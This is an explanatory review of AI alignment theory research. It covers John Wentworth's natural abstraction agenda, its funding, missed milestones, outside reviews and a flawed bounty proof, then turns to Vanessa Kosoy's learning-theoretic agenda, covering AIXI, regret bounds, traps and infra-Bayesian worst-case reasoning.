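A reader asked how this result compared with the earlier image experiment, which had worked "quite well". Wentworth replied that the two had been about equally successful, but that he and Lorell had set a much harder goal the second time. In 2022 he had wanted to move anything in the picture in any natural way, whereas in 2024 they wanted to move one person's head. Someone who read only the yearly updates would have seen a success followed by a failure, although the method had worked about as well both times.

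They also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. A program that simulates air or water can't follow every molecule, so a person has to decide which summaries matter at each scale and write separate code for them. Wentworth hoped natural latents could identify the right summaries automatically. He thought a program that did this well would make existing fluid simulators obsolete, and engineers could easily check such a claim by comparing speed and accuracy. The project had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024. By then he and Lorell had started another project with an image generator, but he did not mention it in the 2025 update.

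Some readers questioned the choice of images, since most interpretability researchers study language models. One argued that concepts are much easier to find in text. An image is a grid of coloured dots that shows a three-dimensional scene from one angle, while the word "chair" already largely identifies the object. Wentworth answered that he wanted to understand exactly how objects are identified. A researcher who finds a relationship between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model still has to explain how the words relate to actual humans and dogs. He argued that the route from pixels to physical objects is shorter.

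His answer makes sense if the aim is to learn how concepts arise from raw data. He also recommended that most interpretability research focus on image networks, but his answer is a less convincing reason for that. Another reader pointed out that many questions about networks, such as why they divide into modules, probably have similar answers for image and text networks. A third suggested trying the method on a very large image model, because bigger networks sometimes have cleaner internal structure, but thought Wentworth might not be able to afford it.

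### From a coming paradigm to the next foothold

At the end of 2022, Wentworth thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead. Theory had gone considerably faster than he expected and practice slightly slower. He warned that this pattern can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but said the difference was still too small to worry him much. The theoretical progress he counted included a proof that he later withdrew.

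He had also become less committed to ambitious value learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing alignment theorist, had persuaded him to reconsider "corrigibility", roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. Wentworth had seen it as a loose collection of desirable features, but now thought it might be a natural concept. He also thought engineers should choose a target by finding out which candidates an AI system could already represent. These changes did not affect his daily work, because every version of the plan needed a theory of abstraction.

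Much of his confidence came from what he expected other researchers to do soon. By early 2022, he wrote, he and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, were working on roughly the same problem. Interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching it from the experimental side. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would mainly be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Interpretability researchers would run the experiments, and theorists would work out what kinds of structure they should look for.

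Two years later he had largely given up on the field developing a shared paradigm, and his estimate of the chance of a good outcome had fallen below 50%. He and Lorell now assumed they would have to do more of the work themselves, and they estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this difficult but plausible, because he believed working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. He also said the two of them had achieved far more than he would have predicted in 2020.

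These statements are more consistent than they look. If Wentworth had been counting on many other people to help, losing that help would put him behind even if his own research had gone well. But he judged his productivity only by his own impression, and readers cannot tell whether it had tripled or whether tripling it again would be enough.

The time available had also become less certain. At the end of 2024 he thought a lot depended on whether models like OpenAI's o1 and o3, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, could improve themselves without human help. If they could, he expected that to happen in two to three years. His median guess was that they could not, in which case AGI was perhaps ten years away and AI would probably go through a period of disappointment and falling investment within about a year.

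Since 2021 Wentworth had said that he would change strategy only if AGI seemed 18 to 24 months away, and that he would then build the best alignment method he could from whatever theory existed. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* he still intended to concentrate on foundations "until very late in the game". A reader asked how his expectations about timing had changed and suggested that there might be about five years left.

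By then Wentworth and Lorell had moved on from natural latents as their main focus. Wentworth called natural latents a major "foothold" on the problem, and said that he and Lorell did not yet know what the next one would look like. One gap is getting from a summary back to the details. Natural latents may capture everything about one patch of gas that matters to distant patches, but they do not provide a way to generate a realistic arrangement of the molecules inside it. That would first require realistic conditions at the edge of the patch, and nobody has a general method for producing those either.

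Wentworth also wanted to know why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with boxes and connecting lines, as in a circuit diagram. Perhaps some property of the world makes this format natural. A commenter suggested instead that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. For example, no textbook has a diagram explaining why methanol freezes at about −98°C rather than −96°C, because the diagram would need an enormous number of arrows. If so, the diagrams reflect human memory more than the world, and a very different mind might not use them.

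In 2021 Wentworth expected most of the work ahead to be on "selection theorems", which would show what kinds of internal structure evolution or training tends to produce. He hoped to explain, for example, why organisms and networks divide into fairly separate modules. By 2023 he thought another group of researchers had the right approach to this in singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the shape of the space of possible solutions affects learning. He hoped the two lines of work would eventually combine in a "grand theorem" showing that the internal structures of a trained system tend to match the natural abstractions around it.

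A commenter on the 2025 update doubted that singular learning theory was ready for this. In its standard form, the theory describes a learner that considers every possible solution, whereas real networks improve by small steps from where they are. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place. A network taking small steps would have to find it by chance, and the time needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the network can build the same solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the time grows exponentially only with the size of the largest piece. What a network learns therefore depends on the route to a solution as well as on the solution. The commenter had not worked this out formally, but the argument suggests that the "grand theorem" needs more than a simple combination of existing theories.

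### The grants

In April 2021, about eight months before Wentworth published *The Plan*, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) granted him $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. The LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) reports that four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one scored it lower and one did not score it.

Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the application, was excited about the project. He thought a better understanding of abstraction would help researchers understand how models work internally. He would have supported Wentworth anyway, because he believed that researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure" and feel free to follow ideas that others found less promising. He added that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski also thought highly of Wentworth's work.

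Garrabrant, Demski and Hubinger were all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its theoretical work on agents. Hubinger considered MIRI researchers good judges of this kind of theory. All three were well informed, and they were not simply praising their own approach, since John Wentworth had argued in *The Plan* that MIRI had been asking "not-quite-the-right-questions", though he still thought it the best organisation in the area. But three people from one small institute are a narrow group of referees. The case for tenure also rests on past work, so it gave Wentworth no deadline to meet.

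In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues listed another $50,000 for Wentworth to do six months of general research, the grant that the managers passed to a private donor. Hubinger wrote that Wentworth had consistently impressed him and was experienced enough for open-ended work. The six months probably overlapped with the period in which Wentworth hoped to finish his algorithms, but Hubinger did not make the grant depend on his finishing them. The managers also paid Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka knew little about Eziz but was keen for more people to work on Wentworth's research.

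Wentworth also reportedly received $30,000 from the LTFF in 2019, $180,000 in 2022 and $200,000 in 2023, as well as a recommendation for $258,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025. Including the two 2021 grants, the total is about $753,000. The public explanations are most detailed for the early, smaller grants because the LTFF's write-ups later became shorter. The SFF named nine of its twelve application evaluators for 2025, and the other three chose to remain anonymous.

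If those figures are right, the largest sum came within a year of Wentworth's announcement that he had lost hope of a shared paradigm. The increase does not necessarily mean that funders had become more confident in him, because the later grants may have covered longer periods and by 2023 he was working with Lorell.

### What counts as a missed milestone

Wentworth's clearest miss was the algorithms he had planned for mid-2022. He had named a product and a date, and someone else could have tried the demonstration. He reported the failure himself within six months of the deadline. He was equally open about the image editor, which he could have left out without anyone noticing. Readers who reviewed the posts praised his openness, and one wished that everyone doing important research would publish a similar account each year.

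Wentworth's forecast of three years for core theory is harder to score. It was not a strict deadline, because he expected theory and practice to overlap, and he never said which results would complete the theory. Still, the theory is late by his own roadmap. In 2021 he treated abstraction as the first piece, with selection theorems to follow. Natural latents advanced his earlier mathematics, but in 2025 he was still looking for the next step on abstraction.

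Wentworth gave a 40% chance that the field would converge, so his forecast would not be a miss even if the field had clearly failed to do so. Settling whether it converged would require agreement on what it means for a field to work "primarily" on something. His five-year forecast of a paradigm has the same problem, and it also runs until about the end of 2026. He gave up on it two years early, which is more candid than waiting for the deadline, but he did not describe what evidence had changed his mind.

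Even his sense of how hard practical work would be is difficult to check. At the end of 2024, a reader reminded Wentworth of his earlier warning about theory moving fast while practice lagged, and worried that he might never get good results from deep learning. Wentworth replied that getting from theory to practice had been about as difficult as he expected. He worried more about the opposite mistake, in which researchers learn a great deal about today's networks and find that it doesn't apply to the next generation. That concern is reasonable, but it also means that a lack of results on current networks would be only weak evidence against his theory.

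One commenter on the 2025 update wrote that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress for someone who had said he needed to work three to four times faster, but admitted to not having followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024. The commenter thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a very general theory, when he should have been studying many particular concepts and generalising slowly. To the commenter, natural latents seemed to treat an individual object, such as one tree, in much the same way as the category "tree", although people who study the meaning of language learn to separate the two at the beginning.

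Another reader agreed, and guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts. The first commenter thought this went much too far and ranked Wentworth third among all thinkers on the philosophy of alignment. The second reader put him in the top ten for understanding alignment, but did not accept that he was close to a definitive theory of concepts. Neither returned to the question of how fast the work was going.

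## What outsiders found when they checked natural abstraction

Two reviews of Wentworth's mathematics appeared twelve days apart in March 2023. The first and longer one was by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan. Chan wrote a full proof of the Telephone Theorem, Lang proved the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, and Jenner wrote most of the text. Lang did his part through MATS, the mentoring programme in which Wentworth had trained new researchers. The three met Wentworth to check that they had understood him and showed him a draft before publishing.

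Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the second, *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*. He had studied the work in 2022, partly by questioning Wentworth during a cross-country journey of about 36 hours and then online. Soares had pursued a similar idea years earlier and hoped Wentworth would get further. He never finished the careful review he had planned, and after about a year he published what he had.

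### Two proofs and a withdrawal

Wentworth had published fairly detailed sketches of both theorems about 18 months before the first review. In his post on redundancy, he wrote that he would mostly ignore the technical subtleties and hope a mathematician came along to clean them up. Jenner and colleagues were the first to prove either theorem in full, and both sketches turned out to be essentially sound.

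Wentworth's proof of a third result, a link between abstraction and exponential-family distributions, also failed. He had announced the proof in his 2022 update. The argument started from a system in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, and it required the system to keep that structure once an observer knew the redundant information. Wentworth told Jenner and colleagues that his proof of this step was wrong and that he now thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false. The correction appeared in their review about three months after he had announced the proof.

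Wentworth had also described the core theory as "80% nailed down", but the reviewers disagreed. No theorem showed that any particular kind of mind would learn natural abstractions. The mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system at once, so it could not separate a gear's rotation and its temperature into two concepts. No theorem showed that the summaries were small, either. Wentworth had called a claim about small summaries "basically proven", while admitting that he had not yet dealt with their size.

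Wentworth accepted most of this. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" about the small summaries. From his experience of physics, he had assumed that a quantity that stays exactly the same from place to place will also be simple. He now thought this was arguably false in general.

### Two particles, described two ways

All of Wentworth's definitions require someone to divide a system into variables first. Jenner and colleagues objected that different divisions can give different abstractions, and illustrated this with two particles that are always on the same side of a central point.

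Suppose the two particles are on a line, and their positions are equally likely to be (4, 2), (2, 4), (−4, −2) or (−2, −4). If someone deletes the first particle's position, they can restore it from the second's. For example, if the second is at 2, the first must be at 4. All the information in the system is therefore redundant and survives any amount of resampling.

A physicist might instead describe the same system by the midpoint between the particles, which is 3 or −3, and by the first position minus the second, which is 2 or −2. These two numbers are independent, so if the midpoint is deleted, the difference doesn't help recover it, and a guess will be right only half the time. Described this way, the system has no redundant information, although nothing about the particles has changed.

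Wentworth replied that the universe has a preferred division into variables, because physical influences are local. A variable that mixed the states of five distant patches of space would make no sense, and an agent's senses would not normally mix them that way either. People can still describe what happens inside each patch however they like, and he argued that their choice will not affect the result if the definition resamples small groups of variables together.

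This works for the two particles if they are close together, since resampling both at once destroys their shared information under either description. It is less convincing for large systems. One reviewer pointed out that physicists often describe many particles by their common centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which seems reasonable but is not local. Many small local changes to overlapping groups of variables can also add up to a change that involves the whole system.

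Natural latents do not resolve the problem, because the theorem about Alice and Bob assumes that both divide their observations into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually imagine the parts as separated in space or time, but the mathematics does not require this. The theorem would not apply to an AI system that divided its observations in an unfamiliar way.

### A theorem about infinitely many windows

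Anyone who has seen most of the windows on a street can guess a lot about another, such as its rough size and tint. Soares wanted a theory of abstraction to explain cases like this. He concentrated on a theorem about an infinite list of variables. Once an observer knows everything that survives resampling, the information a variable gives about any other feature of the system approaches zero further along the list.

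Soares first broke the theorem with a list that repeated the same variable forever. Wentworth answered that the variables all had to be different. The theorem then needs infinitely many different variables, but any list of actual windows is finite. Soares also found an infinite system whose behaviour was not the limit of the behaviour of larger and larger finite systems, so he could not assume that the theorem was approximately true even for a billion windows.

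Soares did not doubt that the theorem was correct, but he complained that it had no consequences for the things he wanted to understand. He was happy for physicists to rely, as they often do, on equations that work well in finite cases and break down at infinity, but Wentworth had claimed the same allowance for a result that worked only at infinity.

Jenner and colleagues used a gear to illustrate the same problem. Its rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out every trace of it before any influence reaches another galaxy. A theorem about infinite distance therefore discards the concept it was supposed to explain. They wanted to know whether the world has distinct levels of abstraction at different distances, or whether one level blends gradually into the next.

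Wentworth agreed entirely and said he had been working on finite systems for the past couple of months. He later admitted they had turned out harder than he expected. He also said that when he talked with Soares, his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, and that he lowered it partly because of those talks.

Natural latents largely avoid this objection, because their conditions apply to a finite number of observations and allow for error, as with the 1,000 coin flips. Someone could split the windows on a street by side, like the two halves of the flips, and measure how well each side determines the style they share.

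Soares also thought the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem came close to assuming its conclusion. Wentworth hoped to start from the fact that only a little information is relevant far away, and to derive a simple distribution from it. But the theorem also assumes that a small summary can hold everything an observer's data reveal about that information. This is a separate and quite strong assumption, and it fails for the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. A single number gives the location of the curve's centre, but a statistician has to keep all 1,000 values from 1,000 measurements to preserve everything they reveal about that number.

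Soares wanted to know why good summaries are so common in the real world, but the theorem assumed they exist. Wentworth called this "a great big gap" and said he had kept confusing the two kinds of smallness. Natural latents allow for error but do not fill this gap, because their theorems also assume that a suitable summary exists.

### Information that nobody can use

Two minds can have the same information in forms so different that neither can understand the other's. Jenner and colleagues illustrated this with functions from cryptography that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though each output comes from exactly one input. In information theory, someone who has the output has all the information about the input, but in practice they know almost nothing about it because working it out could take longer than the age of the universe.

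This matters because people hope to recognise an AI system's concepts, and a theorem that two minds share information does not guarantee that anyone can translate between them. Wentworth agreed and said in 2023 that representation had been his main focus for the previous month. In the 2025 update he still said that natural latents did little to explain it. The later theorem about Alice and Bob has the same limitation.

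### The market that turned down a free pepper

Soares's clearest refutation concerned agents rather than abstraction. In a public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wentworth had argued that markets were a better model of intelligent systems than single agents with fixed goals. He said that nobody could drain a market of money through a cycle of trades, but that a market would sometimes fail to take a guaranteed gain. Soares challenged him the next morning and later wrote up the exchange as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

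In the dialogue, Alice and Bob are the two members of a market. The first deal they are offered would cost Alice one pepper and give Bob two mushrooms, so Alice refuses. The second would give Alice three peppers and cost Bob two mushrooms, so Bob refuses. Accepting both would have left Alice with two more peppers and Bob with what he started with. Wentworth took this as proof that a group of agents does not behave like a single agent.

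Soares replied that sensible people would accept both deals, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper. They could cooperate even without such payments. Suppose they know they will get one of two offers with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each expects to gain about $500,000.

Wentworth changed his mind, though Soares had to explain the point several times before finding an example concrete enough to get it across. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth wrote that an argument he had published four years earlier was wrong, and he developed Soares's reply into a more general one. He imagined choosing a pizza with David Lorell. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least and Lorell likes it most. Wentworth would therefore veto swapping a mushroom pizza for anchovy,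 and Lorell would veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

They can do better by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. Wentworth concluded that a group like this has a reason to adopt a single consistent set of preferences.

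That conclusion is also disputed. One commenter argued that Wentworth had considered only a group that doesn't think ahead and vetoes any swap to an option that a member likes less than the current one. A different rule might avoid the losses without any contract. Soares accepted that plenty of existing systems pass up certain gains. A pancreas, for example, cannot make contracts, and Wentworth still hoped to learn about intelligence from bacteria and markets as they are. This dispute does not affect the theorems about abstraction.

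### Confident posts and cautious conversations

Soares was more troubled by how Wentworth presented his results than by any single mistake. He repeatedly found that a theorem gave much less support to a claim than the surrounding prose had led him to expect. He wondered in a draft whether Wentworth had only meant that the mathematics was suggestive, but Wentworth read the draft and told him that he had not.

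A commenter who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two had not felt misled. Wentworth had said he had interesting approaches but nothing very robust in the mathematics yet. Soares had heard similar warnings but still thought Wentworth oversold the results. The commenter acknowledged that much of this impression came from short conversations. Donors who never meet Wentworth have to rely on his posts, and the commenter said that someone who had read only those might have a different impression.

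Jenner and colleagues wanted Wentworth to state his claims more precisely once he had introduced an idea. One counterexample is enough to refute a precise claim, but a critic of an ambiguous claim has to refute every possible meaning. Wentworth replied that he added formal detail only when he thought he had found the right form for it. He argued that academics often add such detail to make their work easier to defend, even when the detail doesn't match reality. One of the reviewers admitted to having done this, but saw an equal danger in thinking about important problems for years without ever getting a concrete result that anyone can use.

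*Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* is a dialogue that began as part of a grant evaluation. Wentworth had applied to the LTFF for money to continue his research and perhaps release products that would test his hypotheses. Oliver Habryka, who was evaluating the application, suggested holding the discussion in public. Outsiders could therefore see some of what a funder asked, but an interview about plans doesn't replace checking the proofs.

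### A $500 problem

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell asked outsiders a precise question in *$500 Bounty Problem*. They had been using two definitions of a natural latent. Under the stricter, "deterministic" definition, which their later paper uses, an observer who sees either part of the system can work out the latent variable almost exactly. Under the looser, "stochastic" definition, the observer may remain uncertain, as long as seeing the other part as well would not help.

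A reader suggested the example of a room whose temperature determines whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples, where both change at about the same temperature. A person who can see the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature by checking for goose pimples. But they still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is a natural latent only in the looser sense. A deterministic natural latent would be whether the temperature is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs.

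Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that any system that approximately has a stochastic natural latent also approximately has a deterministic one, with errors of a similar size. A proof would be useful because stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data. In May they offered a further reward, in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, for settling whether a system always has an approximately deterministic variable that captures all its redundant information.

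They spent most of the next four months on the first problem, then announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which closed the bounty. They expected the result to support basically all their later work on natural latents. Readers congratulated them. One was especially relieved, because the long run of earlier results had seemed to this reader like minor additions with no progress on the central ideas, and the new proof showed that deeper progress was possible.

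In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred and Jeremy describe how they found that the proof was wrong. They had planned to try for the bounty, and when it closed they decided to study the proof and improve its error bounds. The proof turned a stochastic latent into a deterministic one through a series of changes, each of which was supposed to multiply the error by only a small amount. After about 20 hours, they found a step that failed. They spent several more days checking this, and with Lorell's help they produced examples in which the error from that step grows without limit.

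Two people who were new to the proofs took about 20 hours to find a fatal flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's written argument. Wentworth and Lorell could not fix it, and they added a notice to the top of their post. Jenner and colleagues had hoped that precise statements would make this kind of check possible. Soares had spent far longer trying to establish what some of the earlier claims meant.

Alfred and Jeremy still thought the conjecture was true. They used a computer to search for systems in which the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. When each part of the system could take two values, the total error of the deterministic latent was at most about 1.82 times that of the stochastic one. With three values, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79, but the search was harder because the program often got stuck on suboptimal solutions. They also nearly proved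 the conjecture for two-valued parts in which both values are equally likely, but had not ruled out a better stochastic latent elsewhere.

They could not find a general proof. One approach was to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than very simple deterministic ones, such as a constant or a copy of one part. A commenter found a counterexample. Suppose each part is a string of 20 random bits, and the two strings share their first ten bits but are otherwise unrelated. Those ten bits are a perfect natural latent. A constant misses them, and a copy of one string includes ten bits that can't be inferred from the other. The simple latents can therefore be much worse than the best one, so any proof needs a cleverer approach.

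Wentworth and Lorell announced a new proof in August 2026, a year after the first. It agrees with the numerical searches, but so did the first, and none of the readers who congratulated the pair on that proof pointed out its mistake. The new proof therefore deserves an equally careful check. The mistake removed a way to get from patterns that are easy to find in data to latents that satisfy the stricter definition. It did not affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, which starts from that definition.

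### What a learning theorist would add

LessWrong, the web forum where Wentworth publishes most of his work, asks its members each year to reassess older posts. When members reassessed the review by Jenner and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy praised it and added her own objection to the programme. She argued that its researchers give little attention to learning, although they claim that all minds learn the same abstractions. She thought they should ask how much data and computation a mind would need to learn a particular abstraction, since it might not have enough of either.

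Kosoy also suggested a connection with her own conjecture that two agents of a certain kind, living in the same universe and with access to similar information, will gradually arrive at similar beliefs. But agents could agree about the world and still store their beliefs in different forms, so she thought natural abstraction would need a second result about the language in which minds express what they know. The networks of variables and arrows that Wentworth uses might be close to that language, though she expected the real one to be somewhat different. Her objection reinforces the earlier one about representation. It also gives a reason to expect minds to converge on form as well as content, since a mind that has to learn efficiently cannot use just any format.

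One of the reviewers also looked back on the review, and stood by its criticisms but was unsure how useful it had been. The reviewer regretted not making it clearer that Wentworth's posts were "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewers were. By then, people discussed natural abstraction much less. The reviewer guessed that this was partly because Wentworth was writing less about it and no longer taught at MATS, and partly because newer kinds of safety research had attracted attention.

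### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly an empirical claim. In April, September and December 2021 he seemed to expect experiments soon, but Jenner and colleagues found that no major ones had appeared by March 2023. They thought interpretability researchers were already making progress on the question without his theory.

Wentworth answered that he already had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that for the details he hadn't settled, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. He also didn't think interpretability researchers could manage without a theory of abstraction. He argued that a neural network is already a complete circuit with known inputs, so if those were enough to reveal what its internal parts mean, there would be nothing left to interpret. Interpretability's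 successes had mostly involved small, simple circuits, such as those that detect edges in a picture. One reviewer agreed about this but disagreed with him about how to move on to larger circuits.

The experiments that Jenner and colleagues collected had mixed results. Separately trained image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Language models of different sizes develop components that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Researchers can often line up the internal representations of two networks, and they have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

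But when Li and colleagues compared image networks in 2015, they found several features that appeared in one network and not in another. In 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on problems from group theory, a branch of algebra. Even with the same architecture and the same order of data, the networks learned different representations and learned them in different orders. Chan therefore already had a negative result when he reviewed Wentworth's theory.

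The evidence from animal brains is similarly mixed. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have nerve cells that respond to lines at a particular angle. In some mammals these cells form a pinwheel pattern on the surface of the brain, but other animals have the cells without the pattern.

These results bear on whether minds converge, but they are weak evidence for or against Wentworth's mathematics. Two networks might share a feature only because their training data or design is similar. A difference between two networks does not contradict the theorem about Alice and Bob, which allows them to represent the same information in quite different ways. The group-theory problems are a particularly poor test, because Wentworth developed his theory for physical things such as gases and gears, and it may not cover purely mathematical concepts.

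A direct test would start with the data rather than the networks. Researchers would find a variable that satisfies the conditions for a natural latent, predict that any network that fully explains how the parts of the data are related must contain it, and then look for it. One reader who had struggled to connect Wentworth's work to anything real asked for a similar test. Interpretability researchers had found recognisable concepts such as "Arabic" inside language models, and the reader wanted Wentworth's methods to identify the abstractions in a model like GPT-2.

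## The learning-theoretic agenda: Vanessa Kosoy's problems, methods and theorems

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The resources needed for learning, which she found neglected in work on natural abstraction, are central to it.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) compares the theory she wants with cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure if certain assumptions hold. The proof doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but engineers can learn from it what they have to check. Kosoy hopes to prove in the same way that an AI design is aligned. She thinks experiments alone can't justify the same confidence, because without a theory nobody knows whether the results will hold for larger systems or new designs.

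She also argues that every basic question about agents matters for alignment. An AI system that lacks some aspect of intelligence people don't understand will probably be too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems. If the system has that aspect, Kosoy expects it to be misaligned, because nobody knows how the aspect works and alignment is a small target. This argument supports a very broad programme but gives little help in deciding which question to work on first.

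### AIXI

Kosoy starts from AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and produces the observations and rewards that follow. Before AIXI has seen anything, it gives a program p the weight

w(p) = 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits longer therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. AIXI then drops the programs that conflict with its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

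For example, suppose a light has alternated between red and green 20 times. A program that alternates forever and a program that switches to blue on the next flash both fit the evidence. The second program is longer because it must also specify when to switch, so AIXI expects the pattern to continue.

Nobody can build AIXI, because some of its programs never finish running and no general method can identify them all. A time limit on the programs makes the calculation possible but still impractically slow. Researchers have fast algorithms for much simpler hypotheses, mainly small Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, the world is in one of a fixed list of states, and the next state depends only on the current one and the agent's action. But the list quickly becomes too long, since twenty objects that can each be in ten positions have 10²⁰ possible arrangements.

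Kosoy therefore wants a "frugal" language for hypotheses, rich enough to describe the real world but limited enough for an agent to plan quickly. One candidate builds large models out of parts that don't interact and processes that run on different timescales. An agent can find the best plan for such a model in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the model's description. Kosoy left open how quickly an agent could learn which model is right, and in a later note described the whole search for a frugal language as "very much open".

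### Guarantees in a single environment

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI would be optimal only on average across all the environments it considers, which doesn't guarantee good results in the universe people live in. Kosoy wants a regret bound, which limits how much reward a learner loses in each environment compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

A useful regret bound grows more slowly than the number of steps. If regret after T steps is at most √T, for example, the learner loses at most 100 points in 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step on average, and at most 1,000 points in a million steps, or 0.001 per step. Engineers could also use bounds like this to judge whether an AI system would have enough information to learn human values within a practical time.

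Kosoy suspects that human intelligence has some guarantee of this kind. Evolution selected people who could gather berries and run away from lions, but their descendants can write code and design rockets. AIXI has no such guarantee, because its hypotheses include environments in which no learner could do well.

### Traps

A trap is a change that the agent can't reverse, such as falling off a cliff. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, each leading to a room it can't leave. In one environment, the agent earns one point per step forever behind door A and nothing behind door B. In the other environment, the rooms are swapped.

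If the agent chooses door A with probability q, its expected regret after T steps is (1 − q)T in the first environment and qT in the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more. No algorithm can avoid this, because the agent learns which environment it is in only after making its choice. AIXI considers both environments, so it can't have a useful regret bound that covers every environment it considers.

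Traps also make planning harder. Even when an agent has only a few simple hypotheses, finding a plan close to the best one on average is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Other people create traps too, because they remember being offended and an agent may be unable to undo the effect.

Kosoy suggests giving the agent some actions its designers already know are safe. By exploring these, it might discover more safe actions and explore those in turn. Researchers would compare its performance with that of the best policy that uses only safe actions it could have discovered this way. With a rich set of hypotheses, though, the agent could establish only approximately that a new action was safe.

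Another idea is an agent that can run programs internally and learn from their outputs. Running most programs does no permanent damage, so the agent could learn a lot about computation by trial and error. It could then use this knowledge to plan more carefully in the outside world. Kosoy warns that some programs might be dangerous, for example if they exploited a flaw in the hardware.

### The password game

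Learning can be extremely slow even without traps. In Kosoy's password game, an agent types a string of zeros and ones. The right string takes it to a state where it can stay and earn one point per step, and a wrong string takes it back to the start.

A 20-bit password has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible values. If the agent tries them in any order without repeating any, it needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or roughly 10.5 million key presses, compared with 20 key presses for an agent that knew the password.

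The game can nevertheless be described briefly, with a few rules and 20 bits for the password. Someone who knows the password can also get from any state to any other in at most about 40 steps, even if they have just typed a wrong digit and must finish the attempt before starting again. Learning theorists call this maximum the diameter.

Ideally, regret would depend on how much information the agent has to learn, which suggests a bound that grows modestly with the description length K, the diameter D and the time T. Suppose the bound were √(KDT). Ignoring the short rules, K is 20 and D is 40, so after 1,048,576 steps the bound is about 29,000 points. But by then the agent has had time to try only about 5% of the passwords, and its expected regret is just over a million points.

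A larger constant in the bound would not solve the problem. Each extra bit in the password doubles the number of possible passwords but adds only one bit to the description and about two steps to the diameter. A bound that is polynomial in K and D and grows more slowly than T must therefore fail once the password is long enough.

Kosoy proposes dividing the description into structure and randomness. An agent can learn the rules of the game from experience, but it can find a random password only by brute force. A better bound might allow far more time for the random part. Researchers in algorithmic statistics have ways to measure the two parts separately. Kosoy hopes for such a bound but has not proved one.

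### When the true environment is missing

Regret bounds usually also assume that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. This is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, which is far more complicated than anything the agent could simulate. Learning theorists call the failure of this assumption nonrealizability.

Even AIXI has this problem. It considers only computable environments, but AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing another AIXI. More ordinary agents have a similar problem predicting each other. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed giving such agents a "reflective oracle" to answer questions about one another, but every agent has to use the same oracle, so their designers must coordinate.

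### A coin with an uncertain bias

Kosoy's main response to nonrealizability is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel. In the simplest version, a hypothesis Ψ is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. The agent values a payoff f by its expected value under the worst distribution in the set:

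E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

The agent then chooses the action with the highest worst-case value. Kosoy describes this as a game against an imaginary opponent called Murphy, who picks the distribution.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. A ticket that pays $100 on heads is worth $40 to it, because the lowest possible chance of heads is 0.4. A ticket that pays $100 on tails is worth $30, because the lowest possible chance of tails is 0.3. A Bayesian agent would have to settle on one probability. If it chose 0.55 for heads, it would value the tickets at $55 and $45.

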